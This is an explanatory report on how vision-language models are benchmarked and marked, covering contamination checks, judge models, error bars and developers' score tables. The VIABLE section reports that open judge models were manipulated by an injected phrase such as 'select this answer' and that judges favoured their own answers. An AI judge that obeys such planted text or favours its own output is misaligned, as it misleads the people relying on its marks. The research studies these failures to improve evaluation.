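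A third approach changes the question in a way that shouldn't matter. Song and colleagues moved the correct option to a different position. The clean LLaVA-1.5 scored the same, while the versions trained on the test questions lost 2 to 3 points. They then applied the method to twelve published models, and most scores barely changed on the ScienceQA test questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 2.4 points, but about 300 of its 1,340 answers switched between right and wrong, so that drop could be chance. It lost 5.3 points on questions from the training split, which is unlikely to be chance.

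Shuffling can also miss contamination. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can defeat the method by shuffling options during training, and that a capable model may answer the altered question correctly even if it has seen the original. Park and colleagues contaminated models on purpose and found that none of the existing detection methods they tried was reliable. The text-only check was no more reliable. Without images, LLaVA-1.5 scored 19.4% on MMStar when clean and 8.7% after three training passes over the benchmark's own questions, so the check made the model look less contaminated after it had seen them.

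### Hidden, fresh and regenerated questions

Keeping the answers secret, as MMBench does, makes it harder to train on the test, though the questions and pictures are still public and a determined developer could label them by hand. *MMLU-CF* (2024), a text-only benchmark, also uses its secret test set to detect training on its matching public validation set. Before the validation set was released, 96% of the gaps between models' scores on the two sets were below 1 point. If a later model scores several points higher on the public set, it has probably trained on it.

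*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of image benchmarks, advises treating scores on public questions as upper bounds when there is no secret set to compare them with. This is sensible as far as contamination goes, but errors in prompting or marking can push a score well below what a model can do, as probably happened to Qwen 3.5 Plus at Vals AI.

New questions avoid the problem of old leaks, but they may be harder or easier than the old ones. *Are They the Same?* breaks down the results of three models, and all three did worse on its new videos than on the established datasets. GPT-4o scored 8.0 points lower, InternVL2-4B 7.1 points lower and CoLVA-4B 15.6 points lower. The gaps for the first two may mostly reflect harder videos. If so, roughly half of CoLVA-4B's gap comes from losing the advantage of familiar material.

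Park and colleagues tried to control for difficulty by regenerating the pictures. For a question about the speed limit on a road, they chose a new correct answer at random from the other options. GPT-4o then wrote a detailed description of the scene with the new answer in it, and an image generator redrew the picture from that description and the outlines of the original. The new picture shows the same road with a different number on the sign, so a model that can read the sign should answer correctly and one that has memorised the old answer should fail.

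The table gives results on MMStar. The contaminated versions had made three passes over the original questions.

| Model | Original pictures | Regenerated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, clean | 37.8% | 69.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, contaminated | 50.7% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2-VL, clean | 62.0% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2-VL, contaminated | 99.0% | 56.0% |

The clean models did better on the new pictures because the generator tends to make the important detail larger and clearer. The contaminated models did up to 43 points worse. Real photographs gave a similar result. Park and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on one photograph from each pair in NaturalBench, a benchmark of similar scenes with different answers, and tested it on the other. The clean model scored about 66% on both halves. After three training passes, the contaminated one scored 98.6% on the photographs it had trained on and 53.1% on the others.

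The method is less sensitive to the kind of leak that a web crawl would cause. Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA into 665,000 other training examples and trained LLaVA-1.5 on the mixture once. Its score on the original questions did not rise, and it scored 1.8 points lower on the regenerated pictures than on the originals, a difference of eight questions out of 440. The clean model had scored 4.3 points higher on the regenerated pictures, so comparing the two models still points to contamination, but an outside tester would have no clean copy of a commercial model.

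Regeneration also works only when the answer depends on the picture, and it loses many questions. Image generators often fail at small text and complicated shapes, so people discarded every picture that no longer had one clear answer. They kept 495 of MMStar's 1,500 questions. Using OpenAI's o3 model to filter RealWorldQA saved the human work but kept only 294 of its 765 questions, compared with 440 when people did the filtering.

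## Marking the answers

Testers commonly use fixed rules, a judge model or people to mark a model's replies. Rules cost almost nothing and always give the same reply the same mark, but they can mismark a reply in an unexpected form. A judge model can handle any wording but makes mistakes, some of which favour particular models. Human marking is the standard for checking the other two methods, but it is slow, and people sometimes disagree with one another.

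### Rules that extract the answer

For multiple-choice questions, *Promptception* extracted answers in two steps. A pattern rule looked for a letter that matched one of the options. If it found none, GPT-4o mini read the reply and identified the chosen option. If that failed too, the reply counted as wrong.

To check the method, the researchers read replies to MMStar questions and compared the letters they inferred with those the software had extracted. The letters matched in 99.7% of cases for InternVL2.5-38B and 99.3% for GPT-4o. An error rate of 0.7% could change a score on MMStar's 1,500 questions by at most about 10 answers. But both models usually reply clearly, and the check did not cover the smaller models that gave the strangest replies.

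Some of those replies contained no answer to extract. Several prompts used a placeholder to show where the letter should go, and InternVL2.5-1B and MiniCPM-V sometimes returned the placeholder itself. On one MMStar prompt, this lowered InternVL2.5-1B's score by 21 percentage points. Marking such replies wrong is fair, but the lost points are a poor measure of how well the model sees.

Refusals are harder to score fairly. GPT-4o sometimes declined to answer for safety reasons, and *Promptception* left those questions out of the score. A model that gets 550 of 1,000 questions right and refuses 50 scores 55.0% if refusals count as wrong and 57.9% if the tester drops them. Dropping refusals for only one model therefore gives that model an advantage.

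A tester can check any extraction rule by counting the unreadable replies for each model, then reading a sample of both the readable and the unreadable ones. The sample size matters because even if a tester reads 300 replies and finds no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1%.

Open-ended answers need looser rules. A common one uses F1 to score the word overlap between the reply and the reference answer. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", only half the words match, so the reply gets 0.5 even though it is correct.

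### VQA accuracy

VQA accuracy, which came with the VQA dataset in 2015, deals with varied wording by collecting answers from ten people for each question. VizWiz uses it too. In its simple form, a reply that n of the ten people gave scores

min(n / 3, 1)

so three matching people are enough for full credit. The official version applies this formula to each of the ten possible groups of nine people and averages the results. If three people gave an answer, three of the groups lack one of them and yield 2/3, while the other seven yield 1, for an average of 0.9.

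Suppose ten people answer the question "What is in this tin?"

| Model's reply | People who gave it | Simple score | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| tomato soup | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| soup | 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| cream of tomato soup | 2 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Heinz tomato soup | 1 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| It is a tin of tomato soup | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five replies could be true. The one with the brand name would probably help a blind person most, but it scores less than the vague "soup". The full sentence scores nothing because everything except capitals, punctuation and articles has to match. General-purpose models tend to write sentences, so testers usually tell them to reply with a word or short phrase.

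The highest possible overall score is also below 100%, because no reply can score more than 0.3 on a question that ten people answered in ten different ways. Marking takes no further human work once the human answers exist, but someone has to collect ten for every question. A tester can estimate how many good replies the measure marks down by reading a sample of those that scored below 1 and counting how many a person would accept.

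### Replacing rules with a judge model

A judge model marks freely worded answers more flexibly. It is given the question and judges whether the reply and the reference answer mean the same thing. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) used such a judge to measure how much of the apparent effect of prompt wording comes from the marking. They tested seven models on text-only benchmarks, with 12 prompts per benchmark and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge.

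For each pair of prompts, they compared the two rankings of the models with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (K(K² − 1))

Here K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. With four models, swapping two that have adjacent ranks lowers the value from 1 to 0.8. The table shows the average over all pairs of prompts. Every row covers four models except MATH, which covers seven.

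| Text benchmark | Ranking agreement with rules | Ranking agreement with a judge model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The judge made rankings much more stable on ARC-Challenge, but on GPQA Diamond they still changed considerably from prompt to prompt. The MATH row shows that rule-based marking can do just as well. For MATH, the software extracted the final answer and used an algebra program to check whether it was equivalent to the reference.

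On the three science benchmarks, the rule compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, a method called log-likelihood scoring. The judge marked the model's written reply instead. The improvement therefore shows that log-likelihood scoring is fragile, but not that a judge is better than a good extraction rule such as the one in *Promptception*.

Hua and colleagues checked the judge against three students, who marked 3,600 replies each. They measured agreement with kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

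κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa between the judge and the students' majority vote was 0.92 overall. It was lowest, at 0.67, on NarrativeQA, where the students also agreed least with one another. The wording of the prompt still affected whether answers were correct. On GPQA Diamond, the students gave the same mark under all 12 prompts for only 52% of questions.

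Rosenthal and colleagues found that the format of prompts for image questions affected scores in ways that better reading of the replies could not fix. They measured how often each model replied with a valid option label and concluded that failure to follow instructions played only a minor role. LLaVA-OneVision, for example, scored 91.1% on one benchmark with capital letters as labels and 59.9% with Roman numerals. More than 99% of its replies were valid labels in both cases, so almost all of the difference came from wrong answers that the software could read.

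The same model also shows the opposite problem. With lowercase letters in double brackets, it scored 42.4%, but only 47.5% of its replies were valid labels, and about 89% of those were correct. A more flexible marker might have recovered many points if the other replies contained identifiable answers.

The two studies are compatible. Hua and colleagues show that, on text questions, poor marking can make models look more sensitive to prompts than they are. Rosenthal and colleagues show that, on image questions with labelled options, the format can change which option a model picks. Switching to a judge model fixes the marking problem but doesn't stop the format from affecting the model's choice.

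### Judges that have to look at the picture

Comparing a reply with a known answer is relatively easy, but without one the judge must check the reply against the image, which is harder.

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, gave judges two answers to a question about an image and measured how often they chose the one people preferred. On one benchmark, GPT-4o did so 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it, and the other five judges gained at most 2.9 percentage points from the image.

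The judges mostly chose the answer with more detail. In one example, a judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park. One correctly stated that the name was not visible, while the other gave an invented name and claimed it was inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that the image did not show a name. This is the kind of error that matters most to someone who can't check the picture.

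People preferred the more detailed answer in 68% of that benchmark's pairs, so always choosing it would have been slightly more accurate than GPT-4o. When the more detailed answer was wrong, the judges' accuracy was 41 to 59 points lower than when it was right. Making the answers equally long reduced this gap for GPT-4o from 59.0 to 44.6 points, so length explains only part of it. Zou and colleagues raised accuracy by up to 9.8 points by having the judge first write a corrected answer and then compare both candidates with it.

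GPT-4o and the other judges in that study are no longer the strongest available. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, tested four newer judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5. They took good answers to questions about images and added small errors, such as changing a dalmatian to a labrador or a 15% rise to 12%. People checked that each change deserved a lower mark.

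When the judges scored one answer at a time, they gave 24.6% to 47.6% of the flawed answers the same score as the good ones, depending on the judge and the instructions. When they saw the good and the flawed answer side by side, they failed to pick the good one in 11.6% to 22.8% of cases. Asking for separate scores on defined criteria helped, but a general marking guide on its own often made the scoring of single answers worse.

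Even these figures may overstate how well the judges detect errors, because Khan and colleagues counted any change in a single score as a detected error. They also tested edits that deserved no penalty, such as harmless rewordings. Under one set of instructions, a judge kept the same score for 24.6% of the flawed answers and for 26.3% of the harmlessly edited ones. Its score changed almost as often after a harmless edit as after an error, so a changed score is weak evidence that the judge noticed the error.

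Judges also sometimes described an error in their written explanation without lowering the score. More reasoning effort helped when they scored single answers but generally made side-by-side comparisons worse.

Judges from the same company can also mark differently. Abdoli, Cilibrasi and Al-Shikh (2025), in *Understanding AI Evaluation Patterns*, had GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mark the same 762 image descriptions against human ones. GPT-4o mini was the most consistent and GPT-4o the best at finding errors, while GPT-5 was very conservative and its scores varied widely. Part of the mark came from this formula, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

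score = 0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × completeness − hallucination penalty

If two judges both rate a description 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for completeness, but one sets the penalty at 0.1 and the other at 0.4, their scores are 0.64 and 0.34. A judge model's scores should therefore be published with its exact version, and scores from two versions are not comparable.

### Checking a judge on a sample

One agreement figure is not enough to show whether a judge will distort a ranking. Suppose a judge accepts a share a of the wrong replies and rejects a share r of the right ones. A model with true accuracy s will then score, on average,

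score = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a

With a = 20% and r = 5%, a model that is right 70% of the time scores 72.5%, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 65%. The order is correct, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5. If the judge favours the second model's style and accepts 45% of its wrong replies, that model scores 75% and moves into first place.

The tester therefore needs a hand-marked sample of replies from each model, with separate estimates of a and r for each. If both rates are reasonably small, the tester can correct the scores:

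s = (score − a) / (1 − a − r)

For side-by-side comparisons, a simple safeguard is to show each pair in both orders and count a preference only if the judge picks the same answer both times.

Running a judge also takes time and money. In one test of judges on video questions, a model running on the researchers' own graphics cards took about 13.5 seconds per judgment. At that rate, marking 1,000 replies one after another would take almost four hours.

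### Marking by people

The students who marked answers for Hua and colleagues each received a $75 gift card for about six hours of work, or roughly two cents and six seconds per mark. Marking was this cheap because they only compared short text answers with a reference. Marking a long caption takes far longer because the marker has to check every statement against the picture.

People agree closely when the task is narrow and much less when they have to judge quality. The three students agreed with a kappa of 0.99 on one multiple-choice benchmark, while the annotators who chose between long captions in CapArena agreed on only 68% of pairs. Clear instructions also help, such as the one Hua and colleagues gave the students to mark ambiguous replies as wrong.

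To check human marking, testers can give the same sample to two or more people, calculate kappa, and discuss the disagreements before marking the rest. Hiding the models' names keeps a marker's opinion of a company from affecting the result.

A sound test for assistive uses also needs both sighted and blind markers. Blind people often can't check whether a description fits the picture, so sighted people need to do that. But sighted people may misjudge whether the description would help someone who can't see the picture, so blind people should judge whether it is clear and useful.

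### Judging guidance for blind and low-vision people

In *VIABLE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judge models can mark this kind of help. Their questions came from video clips of outdoor walks, indoor scenes filmed by blind and low-vision people, and hands handling objects. They defined 12 types of error, including unsafe advice, missing evidence and needless repetition, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to insert one or two of them into each reference answer. In one case the altered answer left out a seating area and wrongly stated that the path was safe.

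A judge could name up to two of the 12 error types per answer, so naming two at random would catch a single planted error about 17% of the time. The table shows how often each judge named the planted error, chose the correct answer over a flawed copy in both orders, chose its own answer over the reference in both orders, and gave the same verdict three times in a row.

| Judge | Named the error | Chose the correct answer | Chose its own answer | Same verdict three times |
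|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.6% | 65.4% | 94.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.9% | 50.2% | 73.3% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 24.6% | 27.5% | 87.8% | 87.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24.0% | 34.9% | 67.1% | 41.3% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 23.1% | 34.8% | 70.7% | 27.8% |
| Youtu-VL-4B | 21.6% | 32.0% | 68.9% | 54.9% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 14.9% | 22.7% | 14.8% | 84.7% |

The best judge missed almost half of the planted errors. The two commercial judges were worst at detecting missing evidence, answers that contradicted themselves, and failures to ask the user for clarification. When an answer contained two errors, GPT-5.4 identified both 20.6% of the time. Kimi-VL's verdicts were usually consistent, but it identified fewer errors than random guessing would.

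The test treats the reference as the better answer, so the 94.2% figure for GPT-5.4 doesn't separate a preference for the model's own style from cases where its answer was better. The figure is still a good reason not to let a model mark a comparison that includes its own answers.

The open judges were easy to manipulate. When Zhao and colleagues added a phrase such as "select this answer" to a flawed reply, they chose it in both presentation orders in 33.5% to 60.4% of cases, compared with 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 9.4% for GPT-5.4.

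Retraining Qwen3-VL on 10,000 examples barely improved its accuracy. Giving judges tools that detect objects and estimate distances, along with a fixed order of checks, worked better. This raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on single errors by 2 to 6 points, depending on the type of video. The tools slowed Qwen3-VL to between 64 and 124 seconds per judgment.

Zhao and colleagues also used the judges' feedback to rewrite answers, and asked two blind or low-vision people to compare the results. They preferred the answer based on the improved judge's feedback in 67.5% of 40 comparisons. They rated clarity, usefulness and apparent safety, but could not check the answers against the video. Two people are also too few to represent blind users. The planted errors may be easier to spot than the mistakes models make on their own.

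Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, trained a judge specifically for walking guidance. They first asked six blind or low-vision people to rate descriptions of street scenes for fear, usefulness for action, completeness, brevity and overall quality. The participants wanted a short overview followed by details, with distances in metres or steps instead of general warnings to watch out for cars. They differed on how much detail they wanted.

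Twenty-five sighted people did the large-scale marking, scoring about 2,100 descriptions. They could not judge how frightening a description would be to a blind person, so Kim and colleagues replaced the criteria of fear and usefulness for action with things the raters could check in the picture, such as correct directions and distances, hazards and invented details. GPT-4o mini scored the roughly 1,570 examples used for the final stage of training, so the judge model, VL-GUIDE-S, partly learnt to reproduce another model's marks.

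VL-GUIDE-S is fast because it produces a score directly instead of writing out a verdict. It took about two hours to judge a set of 14,000 captions, while InternVL2-8B took 90. On general captions, VL-GUIDE-S matched human ratings about as well as a judge based on GPT-4o.

The accuracy of VL-GUIDE-S on guidance is less certain. A rival scoring model did slightly better at some comparisons, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the rival adapting too closely to one kind of preference data (overfitting). The guidance scores used for testing also came from sighted raters, who applied criteria that blind people helped to shape. The tests therefore measure how well VL-GUIDE-S predicts sighted people's marks, not how well it predicts what blind people would choose.

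## Comparing two scores: chance, rankings and published tables

A test covers only a sample of the questions a tester could have asked. A different sample would give a somewhat different score even if every reply were graded accurately, so a small gap between two models may come from the choice of questions.

### The margin of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool that nobody sees. The standard error estimates how far the draw typically moves the score from the model's true accuracy over the whole pool. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, then

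standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives the 95% range, which contains the true accuracy in about 95% of such draws. A score of 90% on MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions has a standard error of 0.7 points and a range of 88.6% to 91.4%. The same score on 100 questions has a range of about 84% to 96%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the width of the range takes four times as many questions.

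The formula applies only to answers scored as either right or wrong. For measures that give partial credit, such as VQA accuracy, Miller uses the spread of the scores on individual questions, because the formula would make the range too wide.

Related questions can make a score look more precise than it is. DROP, a text benchmark, asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error tripled, so DROP is about as precise as a test of 1,000 unrelated questions. Image benchmarks that ask several questions about each photograph need the same correction.

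Some of the error comes from randomness in the model's own answers, which a tester can reduce by asking each question several times. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, two attempts per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four cut it by half. More attempts can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 just to remove the randomness, because this can increase the differences between questions. A model with a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly would then always get it right, and one with a 40% chance would always get it wrong.

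*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that the standard errors in typical language-model tests are 40% to 60% too small. If so, a stated margin of error of 2 points should be between 3.3 and 5 points.

### Two models on the same questions

When two models' scores come from separate samples of questions, their errors combine:

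standard error of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

Dividing the gap by this number gives a z-score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that chance alone produces a z-score beyond ±1 in 32% of cases and beyond ±1.96 in 5%. Researchers usually treat 1.96 as the threshold for a real difference.

If both models answered the same questions, a paired comparison is more sensitive. Some questions are hard for every model, and comparing the models question by question removes that shared difficulty. Let b be the number of questions that only model A got right and c the number that only model B got right. For right-or-wrong answers, Miller's paired formula reduces to

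standard error of the gap = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose A scores 80% and B scores 78% on the same 1,000 questions. The unpaired formula gives a range of −1.6 to 5.6 points for the 2-point gap, so B could be the better model. The table shows two sets of answers, either of which would produce these scores.

| | Models mostly agree | Models often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 760 | 640 |
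| Only A right | 40 | 160 |
| Only B right | 20 | 140 |
| Both wrong | 180 | 60 |
| 95% range for the gap | 0.5 to 3.5 points | −1.4 to 5.4 points |

In the first case A is very probably better, and in the second the test doesn't show which is better. Nobody can work this out from the two percentages alone, so testers need to publish the answers to each question, or at least the four counts.

McNemar's test uses the same table, but only the questions on which the models disagree. It calculates how often tossing a coin for each of those questions would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) applied it to Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini on text questions. Under some conditions the models disagreed on fewer than five questions, too few to test.

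Rankings involve many comparisons at once. Nine models form 36 pairs, so even if all nine were equally good, a 5% threshold would flag about two pairs as different on average. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) corrected for this in a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, a text benchmark, and three of the eight gaps between neighbours were no longer significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) tested six models on 1,497 text questions and likewise concluded that claims about rank need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

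Vals AI's final MMMU-Pro ranking has 93 entries, with Claude Fable 5.1 first. Its lead over each of the next five models is small enough to be due to chance, according to the unpaired formula. GPT-5.5 in ninth place and Gemini 3.1 Pro in tenth are one question apart.

### GPT-4o on a hundred videos

*Promptception* also tested eight of its models on MVBench, a benchmark of 4,000 multiple-choice questions about videos, divided equally among 20 tasks. The open models answered all 4,000, but GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which cost money for each use, were tested on only 100 videos, five per task. The table gives scores with the simplest prompt. The ranges and z-scores come from the formulas above. A negative z-score means that GPT-4o scored higher.

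| Model | Questions | Score | 95% range | z-score against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-38B | 4,000 | 70.8% | 69.4–72.2% | 2.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 4,000 | 68.3% | 66.9–69.7% | 1.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4,000 | 66.2% | 64.7–67.7% | 1.4 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 4,000 | 60.6% | 59.1–62.1% | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 59.0% | 49.4–68.6% | – |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 4,000 | 56.5% | 55.0–58.0% | −0.5 |
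| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 4,000 | 53.9% | 52.4–55.4% | −1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 100 | 52.2% | 42–62% | −1.0 |

GPT-4o ranks fifth of eight, but its range covers every position from second to eighth. Only its deficit against InternVL2.5-38B passes the usual significance threshold. Correcting for seven comparisons raises that threshold to about 2.7 standard errors, which makes even this result uncertain. The scores are slightly more precise than the formula assumes, because taking five videos from each task fixes the mix of easy and hard tasks. The added precision could make the difference from InternVL2.5-8B significant, but not the differences from the lower-scoring models.

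The order of the six open models is much firmer. The gaps between neighbouring models run from 2.1 to 5.6 points, and each is statistically significant at the usual threshold even without pairing. The three smallest gaps would need a paired comparison to remain significant after correcting for the number of model pairs compared.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's score of 52.2% is impossible on exactly 100 questions, because every score would be a whole percentage. The model was probably scored on slightly fewer questions, perhaps because some requests failed or it refused to answer.

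*Promptception* also averaged each model's scores over many prompts, after dropping the highest and lowest 10%, which gave GPT-4o 60.8%. Averaging makes the score less sensitive to prompt wording, but every prompt uses the same 100 videos, so the sampling error remains. The paper also reports a standard deviation below 0.3 points across three runs of the open models on MMStar. That figure measures randomness in the answers and does not measure the effect of the choice of questions.

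An easy improvement would be to compare the open models' answers with GPT-4o's, video by video, on the same 100 videos. The researchers would have had to run GPT-4o on about 1,000 videos to narrow its own margin of error to 3 points.

### Many benchmarks in one number

An index averages many benchmarks into a single score. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which companies often quote, combined nine tests in its November 2026 version. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the score.

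The choice of tests can decide the ranking. Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 65.7 to 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the index, which OpenAI used in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Fable 5.1 trailed by 49 to 57 on version 5.0, which Google DeepMind used on its page for Gemini 4 in November. Five of the nine tests in version 5.0 were new since version 4.1.1, and the other four were updated.

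The scale also changes. VentureBeat reported that the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below when version 4.0 replaced its predecessor. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade some of the answers, and scores rose slightly. An index score is therefore hard to interpret without its version number.

An average also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. Raschka, who profiles models on a personal website, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 26.0 overall but 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. Someone choosing a model for one purpose needs the separate scores.

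The index is mainly a test of text, so it measures little about vision. Artificial Analysis reports visual benchmarks such as MMMU-Pro separately. Two of the index's nine tests, GDP.pdf and HLE-Diamond, send images with their questions. GDP.pdf has a weight of 5%. HLE-Diamond has a weight of 10%, but only 272 of its 1,000 questions include images. Questions with images therefore carry about 8% of the total weight.

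Averages of visual tests can mislead too. Roboflow ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro above Gemma 4 26B, with an average of 57.6% against 54.1%, but the first average covers five tasks and the second only four. Each model scored higher on two of the tasks they shared, and Gemma, the cheaper model, was ahead by 10.5 points at drawing boxes around objects. Roboflow (2026) also places GPT-6 Astra fourth of 51 models on that task but eleventh of 58 at reading text in images, which matters more to a blind person who wants help reading a letter.

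Some indexes handle small gaps better by reporting ties. Epoch AI's page *Gemini 3.1 Pro* ranks that model 42nd of 248, tied with five others.

### What preference leaderboards measure

Preference leaderboards rank models by people's choices instead of an answer key. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, a user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into ratings on a scale like that of chess ratings, using the kind of formula that CapArena used for captions. A lead of 100 points means people prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time, and a lead of 20 points means about 53%. Miller credits Chatbot Arena with making error ranges on such ratings common.

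These ratings measure which answer people like better on whatever prompts they bring. A wrong answer can win a vote when the other answer is also wrong. Zou and colleagues found that people also tend to prefer detail. A blind user who wants to know which of two medicine bottles they are holding would prefer a correct three-word answer to a vivid wrong one, but a leaderboard rating does not show which model is more likely to give the correct one.

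Human ratings can be more structured than volunteers' votes. In *Seeing and Understanding*, Li, Jiang and colleagues gave 17 models the same Chinese-language image tasks, and trained native speakers rated the free-form answers on seven-point scales. For open-ended tasks such as image description, one scale measures how well the answer matches the image. Rating that separately keeps accuracy apart from style, but trained raters cost far more per answer than volunteers' votes.

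Some preference ratings come from models instead of people. In the Artificial Analysis index, a test called AA-Briefcase uses a panel of judge models to compare pairs of documents that models produced. The resulting rating R enters the index as (R − 500)/2000 with a weight of 15%, so a lead of 100 rating points adds 0.75 points to the index.

### Checking a published table

Release documents compare a new model with its rivals, usually in a table with one percentage per cell. Those percentages often come from different test settings, and the details tend to be in footnotes.

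**Model version.** OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra lists 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, the test of finding controls in a screenshot, and 87.3% for Claude Fable 5. According to a footnote, the second figure comes from Mythos, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The cells for Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are empty, so this row compares GPT-6 Astra with only one other company's model. On a health benchmark, OpenAI substituted Claude Opus 5 when Fable 5.1 refused to answer, so the Fable 5.1 score includes answers from Opus 5.

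**Reasoning effort.** Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the model's official description, gives the effort setting in each column heading, such as "High" for Gemini and "Max" for Claude. OpenAI instead reports the highest score at any effort setting, without saying which setting produced it. Picking the best of several runs inflates a score. If five settings were equally good and randomness moved each score by a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the five would be about 1.2 points too high on average. More effort does not always help. Two days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the setting at which the model did best on one benchmark from "max" to "high".

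**Tools.** A model that can run code may crop and enlarge part of an image before answering, so a score with tools is not comparable to one without. Google labels its MMMU-Pro row "no tools", and OpenAI does the same for ScreenSpot-Pro. The program that lets a model act on a computer can matter as much as the model. In Google's table, GPT-5.3-Codex scores 64.7% on a coding test with a common program and 77.3% with OpenAI's own. OpenAI also ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with its own program, which changes two settings, so the model's large lead over Claude Opus 5 may partly reflect the set-up. OpenAI says the changes do not specifically target that benchmark.

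**Number of tries.** On SRE-Bench, a test of software analysis, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Only the first figure indicates how often the model will succeed for someone who asks once.

Neither company's table gives the prompt or image size for its visual benchmark, although changes in prompt wording and image resolution each moved scores by many points in the tests described earlier. Google's table also does not specify which version of MMMU-Pro it used. For a related model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google averaged two versions, according to its methods document.

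A company knows how to get the best out of its own model and may run a competitor's less well. According to its methods document, Google ran some rival models itself. It left some scores blank when runs failed, which was better than entering zeros. Claude Opus 4.6 has no score on two olympiad tests because it returned empty replies, and GPT-5.2 has none on a programming test because requests to OpenAI's service kept timing out.

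A score that looks far too low is suspect. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, transcribed a Google table from November 2025, since taken offline, in which GPT-5.1 scored 80.8% on MMMU-Pro but 3.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.7%. The table did not explain the low score. One possible cause is that the service shrank the screenshots and the model gave positions in the smaller images, which would make nearly every click miss.

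When a company copies a rival's published score, it can also leave out the notes on how the test was run. Google's Gemini 4 page lists GPT-6 Astra at 42.4% on ExploitGym, a security test, which matches OpenAI's own figure. OpenAI notes that it removed the six-hour time limit for that run and that this made little difference, but Google's table omits this note.

The size of the test matters as much as the settings. On Chartography, one of two visual benchmarks on the Gemini 4 page, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 72.5% and GPT-6 Astra 71.0%. If the answers are marked right or wrong, an unpaired comparison would need about 6,900 questions to show that the 1.5-point gap was not chance, but the table doesn't give the number of questions.

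### Release documents against independent tests

The table below compares developers' MMMU-Pro scores with those from Vals AI, which used the four-option version. The developers' scores in the first five rows come from Google's page for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those in the last four are OpenAI's figures, taken from LLM Reference, a site that collects published scores.

| Model | Developer's table | Vals AI | Difference in points |
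|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 87.51% | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 88.21% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.5% | 86.67% | 7.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 83.58% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.87% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 88.84% | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.2% | 88.27% | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.7% | 86.47% | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.4% | 85.03% | 6.6 |

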